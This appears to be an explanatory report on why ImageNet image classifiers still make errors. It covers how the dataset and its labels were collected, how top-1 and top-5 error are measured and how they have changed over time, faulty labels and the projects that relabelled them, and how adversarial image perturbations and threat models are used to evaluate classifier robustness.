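# Why ImageNet classifiers still make errors, and how adversarial images increase them

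## The ImageNet test and the two kinds of error

ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. Deng and colleagues (2009) presented the database and their method of collecting it in *ImageNet*, and by August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images. Most published results concern a smaller set with 1,000 classes of object, which the organisers of an annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, settled in its present form in 2012. This set has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep private. Without those labels, outsiders cannot mark a classifier's answers, so they tend to use the validation images as a test. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*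 (2014), which introduced the widely copied VGG network, reports most of its experiments on the validation images. Accuracy on the validation set is still the figure that papers on visual recognition report most often, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

The best classifiers now give a wrong first answer on about 9% of those 50,000 images, judged by the published labels. An attacker can push the accuracy of an undefended classifier close to zero by altering the images in ways that a person barely notices. These two error rates come from different measurements, and a low rate on one does not imply a low rate on the other. This report explains why errors remain on ordinary photographs and why an attacker can increase them so much by altering the images.

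### Where the images and labels came from

The organisers took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy from general to specific. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers picked 1,000 concepts such that none is an ancestor of another, so a list that includes "whippet" cannot also include "dog". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the total number of breeds to 120.

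For each class, ImageNet's creators sent the WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. A search engine returns at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures, so they also searched for related phrases ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translations into Chinese, Spanish and other languages. The training images came directly from ImageNet. For the validation and test images, the organisers repeated the procedure and divided the new pictures randomly between the two sets.

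Search results contain many irrelevant pictures, which people had to remove. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures. They marked every picture that contained an object of that class, even if it also contained other things. Several workers judged each picture, and it stayed in only if a convincing majority had marked it. The number of votes needed varied by class. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of Burmese cats, which might need five workers, while cats in general would need far fewer. The final validation set had 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, with one label per picture.

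Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. Later relabelling projects, including one by Volkov and colleagues, estimated a much higher share of faulty labels. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the problem to the labelling task. Workers confirmed or rejected a single label, set in advance by the search query, without knowing what the other classes were. A worker who knows little about dogs will probably accept a picture of the wrong terrier, and ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds. The task also did not identify other objects in the image, although more than a fifth of the 10,000 validation images that Tsipras and colleagues examined show objects from at least two ImageNet classes.

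### From pixels to a guess

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel (red, green and blue), which gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The classifier, nowadays a neural network, passes these values through many layers of arithmetic and produces 1,000 scores, one for each class. The arithmetic uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network that won the 2012 competition had 60 million.

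The scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all classes:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)]

Here zₖ is the score for class k and pₖ is its probability. All 1,000 probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order and turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so a class that scores half a point higher than another is always about 1.65 times as probable.

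Volkov and colleagues reproduce a validation photograph whose published label is "computer mouse", but which also shows a desk, a computer keyboard, a mobile phone and a window shade, all of them ImageNet classes. Suppose a classifier gives the picture the following scores (invented for illustration), and 0 for each of the other 995 classes.

| Class | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
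| desk | 8.0 | 2,981 | 41.0% |
| computer keyboard | 7.5 | 1,808 | 24.9% |
| computer mouse (published label) | 7.0 | 1,097 | 15.1% |
| cellular telephone | 5.5 | 245 | 3.4% |
| window shade | 5.0 | 148 | 2.0% |
| the other 995 classes together | 0 each | 995 | 13.7% |

Training requires a single number that measures how badly the network did on an image, usually the cross-entropy loss. For one labelled image, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the labelled class, here −ln 0.151, or about 1.89. If the network had given "computer mouse" a probability of 100%, the loss would be zero. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the training images.

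### Top-1 and top-5 error

The classifier's first guess in the table is "desk". There is a desk in the photograph, but the published label is "computer mouse", so the guess counts as wrong. Top-1 error is the share of images whose highest-scoring class differs from the published label. Top-5 error is the share whose label is missing from the five highest-scoring classes. "Computer mouse" comes third in the table, so the classifier got this picture right by the top-5 measure. On a set of 50,000 images, each percentage point of error is 500 photographs.

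Each photograph carries one label because labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a picture labelled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. A classifier cannot determine from the picture which of the two is the label. The organisers allowed five guesses so that a classifier could name both objects in such pictures without penalty.

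In its first years, the competition measured top-1 error as well as top-5 error, along with a third score that weighted each mistake by distance in the WordNet hierarchy, on the reasoning that mistaking one breed of dog for another is a less serious error than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the competitors in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error, the simplest of the three.

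Allowing extra guesses is too lenient, though, when a picture shows only one object. A classifier that cannot tell a whippet from other slender hounds can list five breeds and still get full credit, and Tsipras and colleagues point out that this inflates top-5 accuracy on such images. Top-1 error is too strict, because it counts a correct answer as wrong when the label names a different object in the picture. Neither measure cleanly separates a classifier's mistakes from omissions in the labels.

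### Error on average and error in the worst case

Top-1 and top-5 error are averages over the 50,000 photographs. These photographs are a sample of the pictures that the search queries and the workers' votes would produce, so the error on the sample estimates the error on pictures of that kind. The estimate is precise, with a standard error of only about 0.13 percentage points when the error is 9%. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a classifier gets right, is the same kind of average.

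A classifier's average error on ordinary photographs gives no information about how it handles pictures that someone has chosen to make it fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that barely perceptible changes to photographs could make AlexNet, the 2012 winner, classify them as "ostrich" when it had classified the originals correctly. They named the changed pictures adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering an effective way to make such examples in the same year.

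An adversarial image, then, is one that somebody has altered so that a classifier answers wrongly while a person would still give the original class. To measure how exposed a classifier is to such images, one takes each test photograph, considers all the pictures within some small distance of it, and asks whether the classifier gets any of them wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write this as a worst case inside an average. Let x be an image, y its class, f the classifier and L the loss. The two quantities are

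average case: E[ L(f(x), y) ]

worst case: E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x

where E stands for the average over images. If L is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the first line is top-1 error, and the second is the share of images that have at least one misclassified picture nearby.

Sampling works well for the first line and badly for the second. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. There are also far too many pictures close to a single photograph to check one by one. If each of the 150,528 values may move up or down by at most four steps, most have nine possible settings, and the number of different pictures has more than 143,000 digits. Researchers therefore search for the worst picture with an attack, an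 algorithm that looks for a harmful change, but they can seldom be sure that it has found the worst one.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats the usual test as a workable proxy for the error under an ideal attack, which nobody can compute. That error is itself a proxy for the broader aim of building systems whose worst behaviour is acceptable. The argument applies even without an attacker, because if someone trying hard cannot make a system fail, accidental changes in lighting or camera noise probably will not either, as long as they stay within the range of changes the attacker could try.

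### How large a change, and by whom

Everything here depends on what "close" means. The difference between an altered image and its original is a list of 150,528 changes, one per colour value, and a norm condenses the list into one size. Two norms are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance in 150,528 dimensions.

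The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. For ImageNet it is usually 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Researchers generally rescale colour values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. Under this budget, the attacker may change a pixel's red value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124, a shift of up to about 1.6% of the full range, and may change every other value in the image by the same amount. A value of 2 can go down only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, keep the scale of 0 to 255, so the same budget in their notation is ε = 4. They describe changes of up to 16 as small noise, if a viewer perceives them at all.

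A limit on the ℓ2 norm also allows large changes to a few values. If an attacker moves all 150,528 values by 4/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 6.1. Under the same limit, the attacker could instead switch 37 values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest unchanged. Accuracy under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the norm and ε.

Both norms are crude measures of what a person would see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many values by a large amount, but a person would still see the same picture. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets are highly limited as a model of real threats. They defend them because they are exact enough to test against, and because a classifier that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. A classifier that withstands the small changes may still fail under realistic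 ones. NIST cites a case study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimisation.

The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "ostrich". In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate how each colour value affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights but can often submit images and see either the full set of probabilities or only the winning class. The attacker can also build adversarial images on a substitute model and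 hope that they work on the real one. NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has white-box access, even though this may seem an unfair advantage. They follow a principle familiar from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if its whole design becomes public. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box attack within the same budget.

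Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack within a stated budget. Suppose a classifier gets 910 of 1,000 photographs right, and an attack within 4/255 makes it get 700 of those wrong. Its clean accuracy is 91% and its robust accuracy is 21%, since the 90 photographs it already had wrong count against it in both figures. If a better attack within the same budget succeeds on 850 of the 910, the same classifier's robust accuracy drops to 6%. The figure from any one attack is therefore an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack within that budget.

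## How much error remains on unaltered images

The winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition missed the listed class with all five guesses on 15.3% of the test images. By 2021 the lowest published top-5 error was just under 1%, or about 490 of the 50,000 validation photographs. Top-1 error is about 9% and has barely changed since 2022.

### Top-5 error from 2012 to 2021

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers of weights. The runner-up combined classifiers trained on hand-designed descriptions of image patches and had a top-5 error of 26.2%, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Later leading entries were also neural networks. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had 22 layers and a top-5 error of 6.67%, according to *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014).

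Adding layers did not automatically reduce error. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) describes a plain network of 34 layers that had a higher error than one of 18 layers, even on the training images. The paper introduces shortcuts that carry the input of a few layers past them and add it to their output, which made it possible to train a network of 152 layers, ResNet-152. Six networks with shortcuts, of different depths, together won the 2015 competition with an error of 3.57%. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) reports an error of 3.08%. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) reports 2.251% for SENet, which won the competition in its last year.

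| Year | Classifier | Top-5 error | Images | Networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% | test | 7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.67% | test | 7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | test | 6 |
| 2016 | Inception-v4 with Inception-ResNet | 3.08% | test | 4 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.251% | test | "small ensemble" |
| 2021 | Florence | 0.98% | validation | 1 |

The last row comes from *Florence* (2021), in which Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained a network at Microsoft on 900 million pairs of images and texts from the web. They then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The network's top-5 accuracy was 99.02%.

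Florence still has the highest top-5 accuracy in Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on ImageNet*, a community table of results. The table's entries from 2024 and 2025 are small models with a top-5 accuracy of 96.03% or less. However, papers on the largest classifiers often report only top-1 accuracy, so a stronger model may have a lower top-5 error that nobody has entered.

### Why published error rates are hard to compare

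A network accepts images of a fixed size, so testers cut a square out of each photograph, called a crop. They can use one crop from the centre, or take many crops and average the resulting probabilities. They can also average over several separately trained networks, called an ensemble. These choices change the error a great deal, as the published top-5 figures for ResNet-152 show:

| Test procedure | Top-5 error |
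|---|---|
| One crop of 224 × 224 pixels | 6.7% |
| Ten crops | 5.71% |
| Averaging over five image sizes | 4.49% |
| Ensemble of six networks, including two with 152 layers (test images) | 3.57% |

GoogLeNet's winning figure came from 1,008 evaluations per photograph, with seven networks each evaluating 144 crops. One network with one crop had an error of 10.07%. SENet-154, one of the networks behind the 2017 result, had an error of 4.47% by itself with a single crop. Florence's 0.98% is therefore more fairly compared with 4.47% than with 2.251%, although Florence also had the advantage of larger inputs, at 512 × 512 pixels.

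The difference between validation and test error mattered less in the competition years. Krizhevsky and colleagues' two error rates differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points, and GoogLeNet's error rate was 6.67% on both sets. Researchers can check their designs against the validation labels as often as they like, which could gradually fit the designs to those particular photographs. The Inception team submitted its answers to the competition's server partly to rule this out. Recent papers almost always use the validation images. New photographs are a stricter check, discussed later under errors that come from the models.

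The classifiers also differ in how much training data they used. AlexNet's ensemble had an error of 16.4%, which fell to 15.3% when its designers added two networks pretrained on 15 million ImageNet pictures. The classifiers that Yuan and colleagues compared with Florence had used between 300 million and 3 billion images. Result tables can be unreliable about extra training data. Papers With Code 2, for example, marks Florence as using none. Very large web collections may also contain copies of the test photographs. Yuan and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their training data for the tests in which Florence had no fine-tuning.

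### Sampling error

Even with an identical procedure, a different sample of 50,000 photographs would give a slightly different result. For an error rate p on n independent images, the standard error is

√[ p(1 − p) / n ]

If a classifier mislabels 500 of 50,000 photographs, its observed error is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 0.9% to 1.1%, or 500 mistakes give or take about 44.

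Comparing two classifiers on the same photographs requires a different calculation, because they tend to fail on the same ones. Only the photographs that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If there are d of these among n photographs, the standard error of the difference is about √d / n when the two accuracies are close. For illustration, if d is 2,000, the standard error is about 45 photographs, or 0.09 percentage points. A lead of 10 photographs, or 0.02 points, would then be no evidence that one classifier is better.

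These calculations account only for chance in which images were sampled. They treat every published label as correct, and a larger sample labelled the same way would contain the same kinds of mistakes.

### Comparisons with people

Russakovsky and colleagues measured human error on the same task. An annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, with up to five guesses for each. The annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on those images. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and then labelled 258 test images, with an error of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images.

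In early 2015, two teams compared their classifiers with the human error of 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), subtitled "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", reports an error of 4.94%. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reports 4.82%. The human figure is based on 1,500 images and has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so chance could explain either lead. It also comes from a single person, and the gap between the two annotators shows how much practice matters. The later results of 3.57% and below are clearly lower than the first annotator's error, but they do not establish how well a more experienced person would do.

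The task also requires knowledge that most people lack. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the first annotator's errors to failing to distinguish similar classes, such as dog breeds, and 24% to not realising that the right class was on the list. Failing to distinguish similar classes accounted for only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) therefore reported accuracy on objects separately from accuracy on organisms. Over about a year, trained people gave 40,000 images every label that applied. Five trained people then classified images using all 1,000 classes, and an answer counted as right if it matched any valid label. Overall, the best models of 2020 were about level with the best of the five. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was still 4 percentage points above that of the best model, so the models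 matched people overall only because they did better on animals and plants. This is better evidence than the 5.1% figure because it involves more people and does not penalise them for naming a different object in the picture. However, the study predates the strongest classifiers, and its scores are not comparable with ordinary top-1 or top-5 accuracy.

### Top-1 accuracy since 2022

Top-1 accuracy rose quickly until 2020 and more slowly afterward. SENet-154 reached 81.3% in 2017 with a single crop. OpenCodePapers, another community table, lists 88.4% for a classifier from November 2019 and 90.2% for one from March 2020. Yuan and colleagues list 90.88% for CoAtNet-7 in 2021, and Google's CoCa reached 91.0% in May 2022.

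*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares defended classifiers with the best ordinary accuracy of each year. CoCa's figure remained the highest in the Papers with Code table it used, but such tables miss some results. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported 91.1%, which is about 50 more photographs classified correctly than CoCa. Otherwise, the later entries in OpenCodePapers are lower, including 90.1% for a model with 6.5 billion weights in 2023 and 89.5% for Apple's AIMv2-3B in 2024. Top-1 accuracy rose by almost nine points between 2017 and early 2020, and by about one point over the next three years.

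Only a few very large models reach about 91% accuracy. Most published classifiers are well below that, and the median entry in Bunzel's data has an accuracy of 82.6%.

Volkov and colleagues report a higher accuracy in their relabelling study, 91.33% for EVA-02, a classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet. They left out 1,886 photographs they judged to show no object from any of the 1,000 classes, and they accepted either name where two classes mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". Both changes make the test easier, so the figure is not a new record. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.13% for EVA-02 on a subset of 31,250 images.

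It is unclear from the flat curve alone why progress slowed. The largest models may be making mistakes that more data and more weights do not fix. They may also be close to the highest agreement anyone could reach with labels that are sometimes wrong or arbitrary, a possibility the next section examines.

### Chat models and the effect of the question

Multimodal chat models, which accept images as well as text, do much worse on this test than classifiers trained for it. Volkov and colleagues found that, on the 48,114 photographs with a valid class, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the original label 72.54% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 70.95% and Google's Gemma 4 69.48%.

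These models answer in words instead of scoring 1,000 classes, so the tester has to match each answer to a class. Volkov and colleagues let the models describe the object freely. A separate text encoder then converted each answer and each class name into a list of numbers, and the class with the most similar list counted as the model's guess. A sensible answer can therefore end up in the wrong class. For instance, a model might answer "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class.

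Kisel and colleagues tried several protocols on an older model, GPT-4o, and scored the answers against the original labels:

| Form of the question | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer, matched to the nearest class name | 31,250 | 70.92% |
| Choice from all 1,000 names, with answers off the list counted as wrong | 31,250 | 75.40% |
| Choice from all 1,000 names, with answers off the list matched to the nearest name | 31,250 | 76.40% |
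| Choice from four names, with random alternatives | 625 | 99.62% |
| Choice from four names, with alternatives that EVA-02 tends to confuse | 625 | 90.66% |

The four-option results are so high mainly because the question is easier. If the alternatives to "whippet" are a teapot, a volcano and a violin, the model does not need to distinguish one hound from another. A result near 99% on such a test is a poor measure of accuracy with 1,000 classes.

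Giving a model the full list of class names does not always help. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 68.74% with free answers and 63.86% with the list, partly because about a tenth of its answers were not on the list. Asking for a class number instead of a name reduced its accuracy from 64.16% to 48.00% on a sample of 625 images.

Grouping photographs by class can also inflate measured accuracy. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten photographs at a time. When all ten came from the same class, its accuracy rose from 75.78% to 86.03%, because the model often gave the whole group one label.

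GPT-5.4's 72.5% accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the protocol. With the full set of classes, the choice of protocol changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 5.5 points, while GPT-5.4 trails EVA-02 by almost 19. If GPT-5.4 responds similarly, a better protocol would close only part of the gap. Faulty labels account for another part, since Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels raise GPT-5.4's accuracy by about five points and EVA-02's hardly at all.

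### Five guesses and one answer

Many applications, such as a program that files each photograph into one folder, need a single answer. For these, Florence's top-5 error of 0.98% greatly understates how often its answer would disagree with the published label. Its top-1 error is 9.95%, or about 4,975 photographs. The published label was among its second to fifth guesses on 4,485 of these and outside its top five on the other 490.

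Some of those 4,485 first guesses would not be mistakes in a filing program, because they name another object in the picture. Others, such as those that name the wrong breed of dog, would still be mistakes.

A low top-5 error is more informative when a person makes the final choice. Someone choosing from Florence's five suggestions would find the listed class among them for 99% of photographs like those in ImageNet. Five random guesses would include it 0.5% of the time.

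The average can also hide large differences between classes. The classifier in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had an overall top-5 error of 4.94%. It made no top-5 errors in 113 classes, but missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. The validation set has 50 photographs per class, so 490 misses could mean one mistake in each of about half the classes, or 49 mistakes in each of ten classes.

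## Errors that come from the labels

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels name something the picture does not show. A classifier that named only objects in the picture could therefore match at most about 88% of the original labels. The best classifiers match about 91%, so they must sometimes give the original wrong label.

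### What is wrong with the labels

Some labels name the wrong thing. A photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) includes photographs of a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill". Nobody had offered the original annotators "school bus" as an alternative label.

Animal labels are harder to check because the checker has to know the species. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues asked an expert to relabel four classes from the weasel family. The original label was right for 68% of the minks, 44% of the weasels, 32% of the polecats and only 2% of the black-footed ferrets (one photograph out of 50). Luccioni and Rolnick worked with ecologists on the 269 wild animal classes for *Bugs in the Data* (2022) and found problems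 with the classes themselves, judging 11.5% to be unclearly defined and 11.9% to overlap with others.

Other labels are right but incomplete. One photograph labelled "hammer" also shows a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit, which are all ImageNet classes. Some classes almost always appear together, such as "sports car" and "car wheel". People often disagree about which object is the main one, so labelling only the main object would not settle such cases.

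A third fault is that some classes overlap. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate classes with interchangeable names. The images for "sunglasses" and "sunglass" show the same thing, although WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires. Some classes contain others, although the organisers tried to avoid this. Every bathtub is a tub, and African and Indian elephants are also "tuskers". *Flaws of ImageNet* lists 151 classes with such problems. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with written class names, was 73.5% accurate on these classes and 86.6% accurate on the rest.

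Some photographs show nothing from ImageNet's list of classes. About 80% of the "black-footed ferret" photographs show domestic ferrets, and some of the "weasel" photographs show voles. Neither animal has its own class, so any answer is wrong, but the test still counts the original label as correct.

A class can mean one thing in the training set and another in the validation set, whose photographs the organisers collected up to three years later. The training photographs for "canoe" are mostly of canoes, while all 50 validation photographs show kayaks. OpenCLIP recognised 48% of them when the class was named "canoe" and 100% when it was named "kayak". In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires. Also, 797 validation photographs have an exact copy in the training set, always with a different label.

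### The first relabellings

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set in 2020 and called the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels". They collected candidate classes for each photograph from six image models and added the original label. They kept the original label without human review if all six models agreed with it. Five people judged each of the remaining 24,889 photographs, with up to eight candidate classes side by side, and said whether each class was present. A statistical model then estimated how reliable each person was and combined their answers. This gave 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. Beyer and colleagues left out the other 3,163 photographs because they had no accepted label.

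"Are we done with ImageNet?" introduced a new set of labels, called ReaL, and counted a classifier's first guess as right if it matched any of a photograph's ReaL labels. By this measure the original labels were only 90.02% accurate, and two classifiers, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored slightly higher, at about 90.5%. The new labels also made recent progress look smaller. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

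In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a classifier to flag photographs whose labels contradicted its confident predictions, and asked people to check only those. According to Volkov and colleagues' tally of the results, people checked 5,440 ImageNet photographs, assigning a single different class to 1,398 of them and no class to 891. These counts are a minimum for the validation set, since nobody checked the photographs that the classifier had not flagged.

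### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues released their relabelling, ReImageNet, in August 2026. They trained seven annotators, who drew a box around each object and named its class. The annotators were not wildlife experts, but they could look up species on iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked photographs.

The team divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that no annotator had to remember them all. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its pictures and wrote down what each class meant in practice. For example, WordNet defines the class "ear" as a spike of grain, but most of the photographs show corn on the cob. In such cases, the team generally preferred to change the definition rather than discard the pictures. The annotators also saw boxes from an object detector and the 20 classes that OpenCLIP ranked as most likely. The team occasionally gave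 several annotators the same photographs, without telling them, to compare their answers.

At first, annotators had to label every visible object. They found some that were a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then limited the rule to objects that stand out when a person first views the picture. A second round of checks, with suggestions from chat models, is still under way, and Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes.

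They score a classifier as follows. Let I be the set of test images, N the images with no valid class, pᵢ the classifier's first guess for image i, and Lᵢ the set of classes the annotators found in it. E is a list of pairs of classes that mean the same thing. Then

Acc = (1 / |I∖N|) × Σ αᵢ, summed over the images in I∖N

αᵢ = 1 if pᵢ is in Lᵢ*, and 0 otherwise

Lᵢ* = Lᵢ together with every class b that forms a pair {a, b} in E with some a in Lᵢ

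Among images with at least one valid class, accuracy is the share for which the classifier's first guess is any valid class or its synonym. This is more lenient than ordinary top-1 accuracy when an image has several valid classes, so Volkov and colleagues also test crops that show a single object.

The table gives their counts, with the accuracy of EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 under the formula above.

| Classes found by ReImageNet | Photographs | Share | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
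|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, the same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% | 96.91% | 80.92% |
| Several, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% | 96.68% | 80.59% |
| One, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% | 35.58% | 46.11% |
| Several, without the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% | 29.78% | 40.16% |
| None | 1,886 | 3.8% | not scored | not scored |

The original label is wrong in the last three rows, which contain 6,036 photographs, or 12%. Of all photographs, 33.3% have several valid classes. Only 57.4% meet the assumption behind the usual top-1 test, that a photograph has exactly one valid class and the original label names it.

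### Why the relabellings disagree

The relabelling projects agree that the original labels have many faults, but they often disagree about which labels are wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet* compared the projects that existed in 2024. It found that 57.2% of the validation photographs had been reviewed by more than one project, but that all of a photograph's reviewers agreed on its labels for only 33% of the validation set. The original label was nearly always right for the photographs they agreed on.

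*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ReaL with ReImageNet on 48,912 photographs, leaving out those where ReImageNet's annotators were unsure. The two projects agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of the photographs. Because most labels are right, they would have agreed on about 77% even if each had rejected the same number of labels at random. Both rejected the original label for 3,008 photographs, ReImageNet alone for another 2,402, and ReaL alone for 4,448.

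Much of the disagreement between ReaL and ReImageNet comes from their labeling procedures. ReaL's annotators could accept only classes that a model or the original label had suggested, and they accepted none for 6% of the photographs. ReImageNet's annotators could draw a box around any noticeable object. For animals, ReaL counted the original label as an extra vote, reasoning that the search results often came from expert websites, while ReImageNet's annotators looked species up. Each project also had to decide what an unclear class meant and how small an object had to be to ignore. ReImageNet's first rule was to include every object, which helps explain why it found several classes in 33.3% of the photographs and ReaL in only 14.9%.

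These choices have a large effect on a strong classifier's measured error. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 against the labels of several projects, which covered different numbers of photographs:

| Labels | Photographs with a valid class | Original label rejected | EVA-02's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| ReImageNet | 48,114 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| ReaL | 46,837 | 9.7% | 8.6% |
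| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 15.3% | 15.3% |

The choice of photographs explains little of this. When Volkov and colleagues applied ReImageNet's labels to the photographs used by each of the other three projects, EVA-02's error was always about 9%. Its error varies mostly with the share of original labels that a project rejects. The number of errors attributed to wrong labels therefore depends on whose corrections one accepts. The calculations below use ReImageNet because it covers the whole set and its annotators could add classes that no model had suggested.

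### How often classifiers repeat wrong labels

A low top-5 error is itself evidence that classifiers repeat wrong labels. With a top-5 error of 1%, a classifier misses the original label on 500 of the 50,000 photographs. ReImageNet's annotators found no valid class in 1,886 photographs, so the original label is wrong on every one of them. Even if all 500 misses were among these, the classifier must have included the wrong label in its five guesses on the rest:

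1,886 − 500 = 1,386 photographs

Florence, with its top-5 error of 0.98%, is in this position. The same subtraction for all 6,036 wrong labels gives at least 5,536 photographs.

Five random guesses would include the original label on only about nine of the 1,886 photographs. But the classifier has to choose a class from the list, and the original label may be the closest one. For example, "black-footed ferret" is a reasonable answer for a domestic ferret. The calculation shows that classifiers can predict the wrong labels, but not how they do it.

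Volkov and colleagues give accuracies on the original labels both with and without the 1,886 photographs. The difference implies that EVA-02's first guess was the original label on about 75% of them, compared with about 40% for GPT-5.4, a general model. Both models might choose the original label often because it was the closest available answer, but that wouldn't explain why EVA-02 chose it almost twice as often.

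Wrong labels also matter for the errors that remain after correction. EVA-02's accuracy of 91.38% under ReImageNet leaves 4,147 errors on the 48,114 photographs with a valid class. The error rates in the table show where they are:

- Original label right: 28,685 × 3.09% + 15,279 × 3.32% ≈ 1,393 errors
- Original label wrong: 2,763 × 64.42% + 1,387 × 70.22% ≈ 2,754 errors

Two thirds of EVA-02's remaining errors fall on the 4,150 photographs (8.6% of the total) whose original label was wrong. On the other 43,964, its error rate is about 3.2%. That rate probably makes the model look better than it is, because a photograph that the original workers and the new annotators labelled the same way is likely to be easy.

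### Learned habits or difficult pictures?

Correcting the labels raises the chat models' accuracy on photographs with a valid class, by 5.1 points for GPT-5.4, 5.4 for Gemma 4 and 6.1 for Qwen3-VL. EVA-02's accuracy rises by only 0.05 points, or about 24 photographs. This is surprising, because if about 12% of the labels are wrong, correcting them should help a good classifier more than that.

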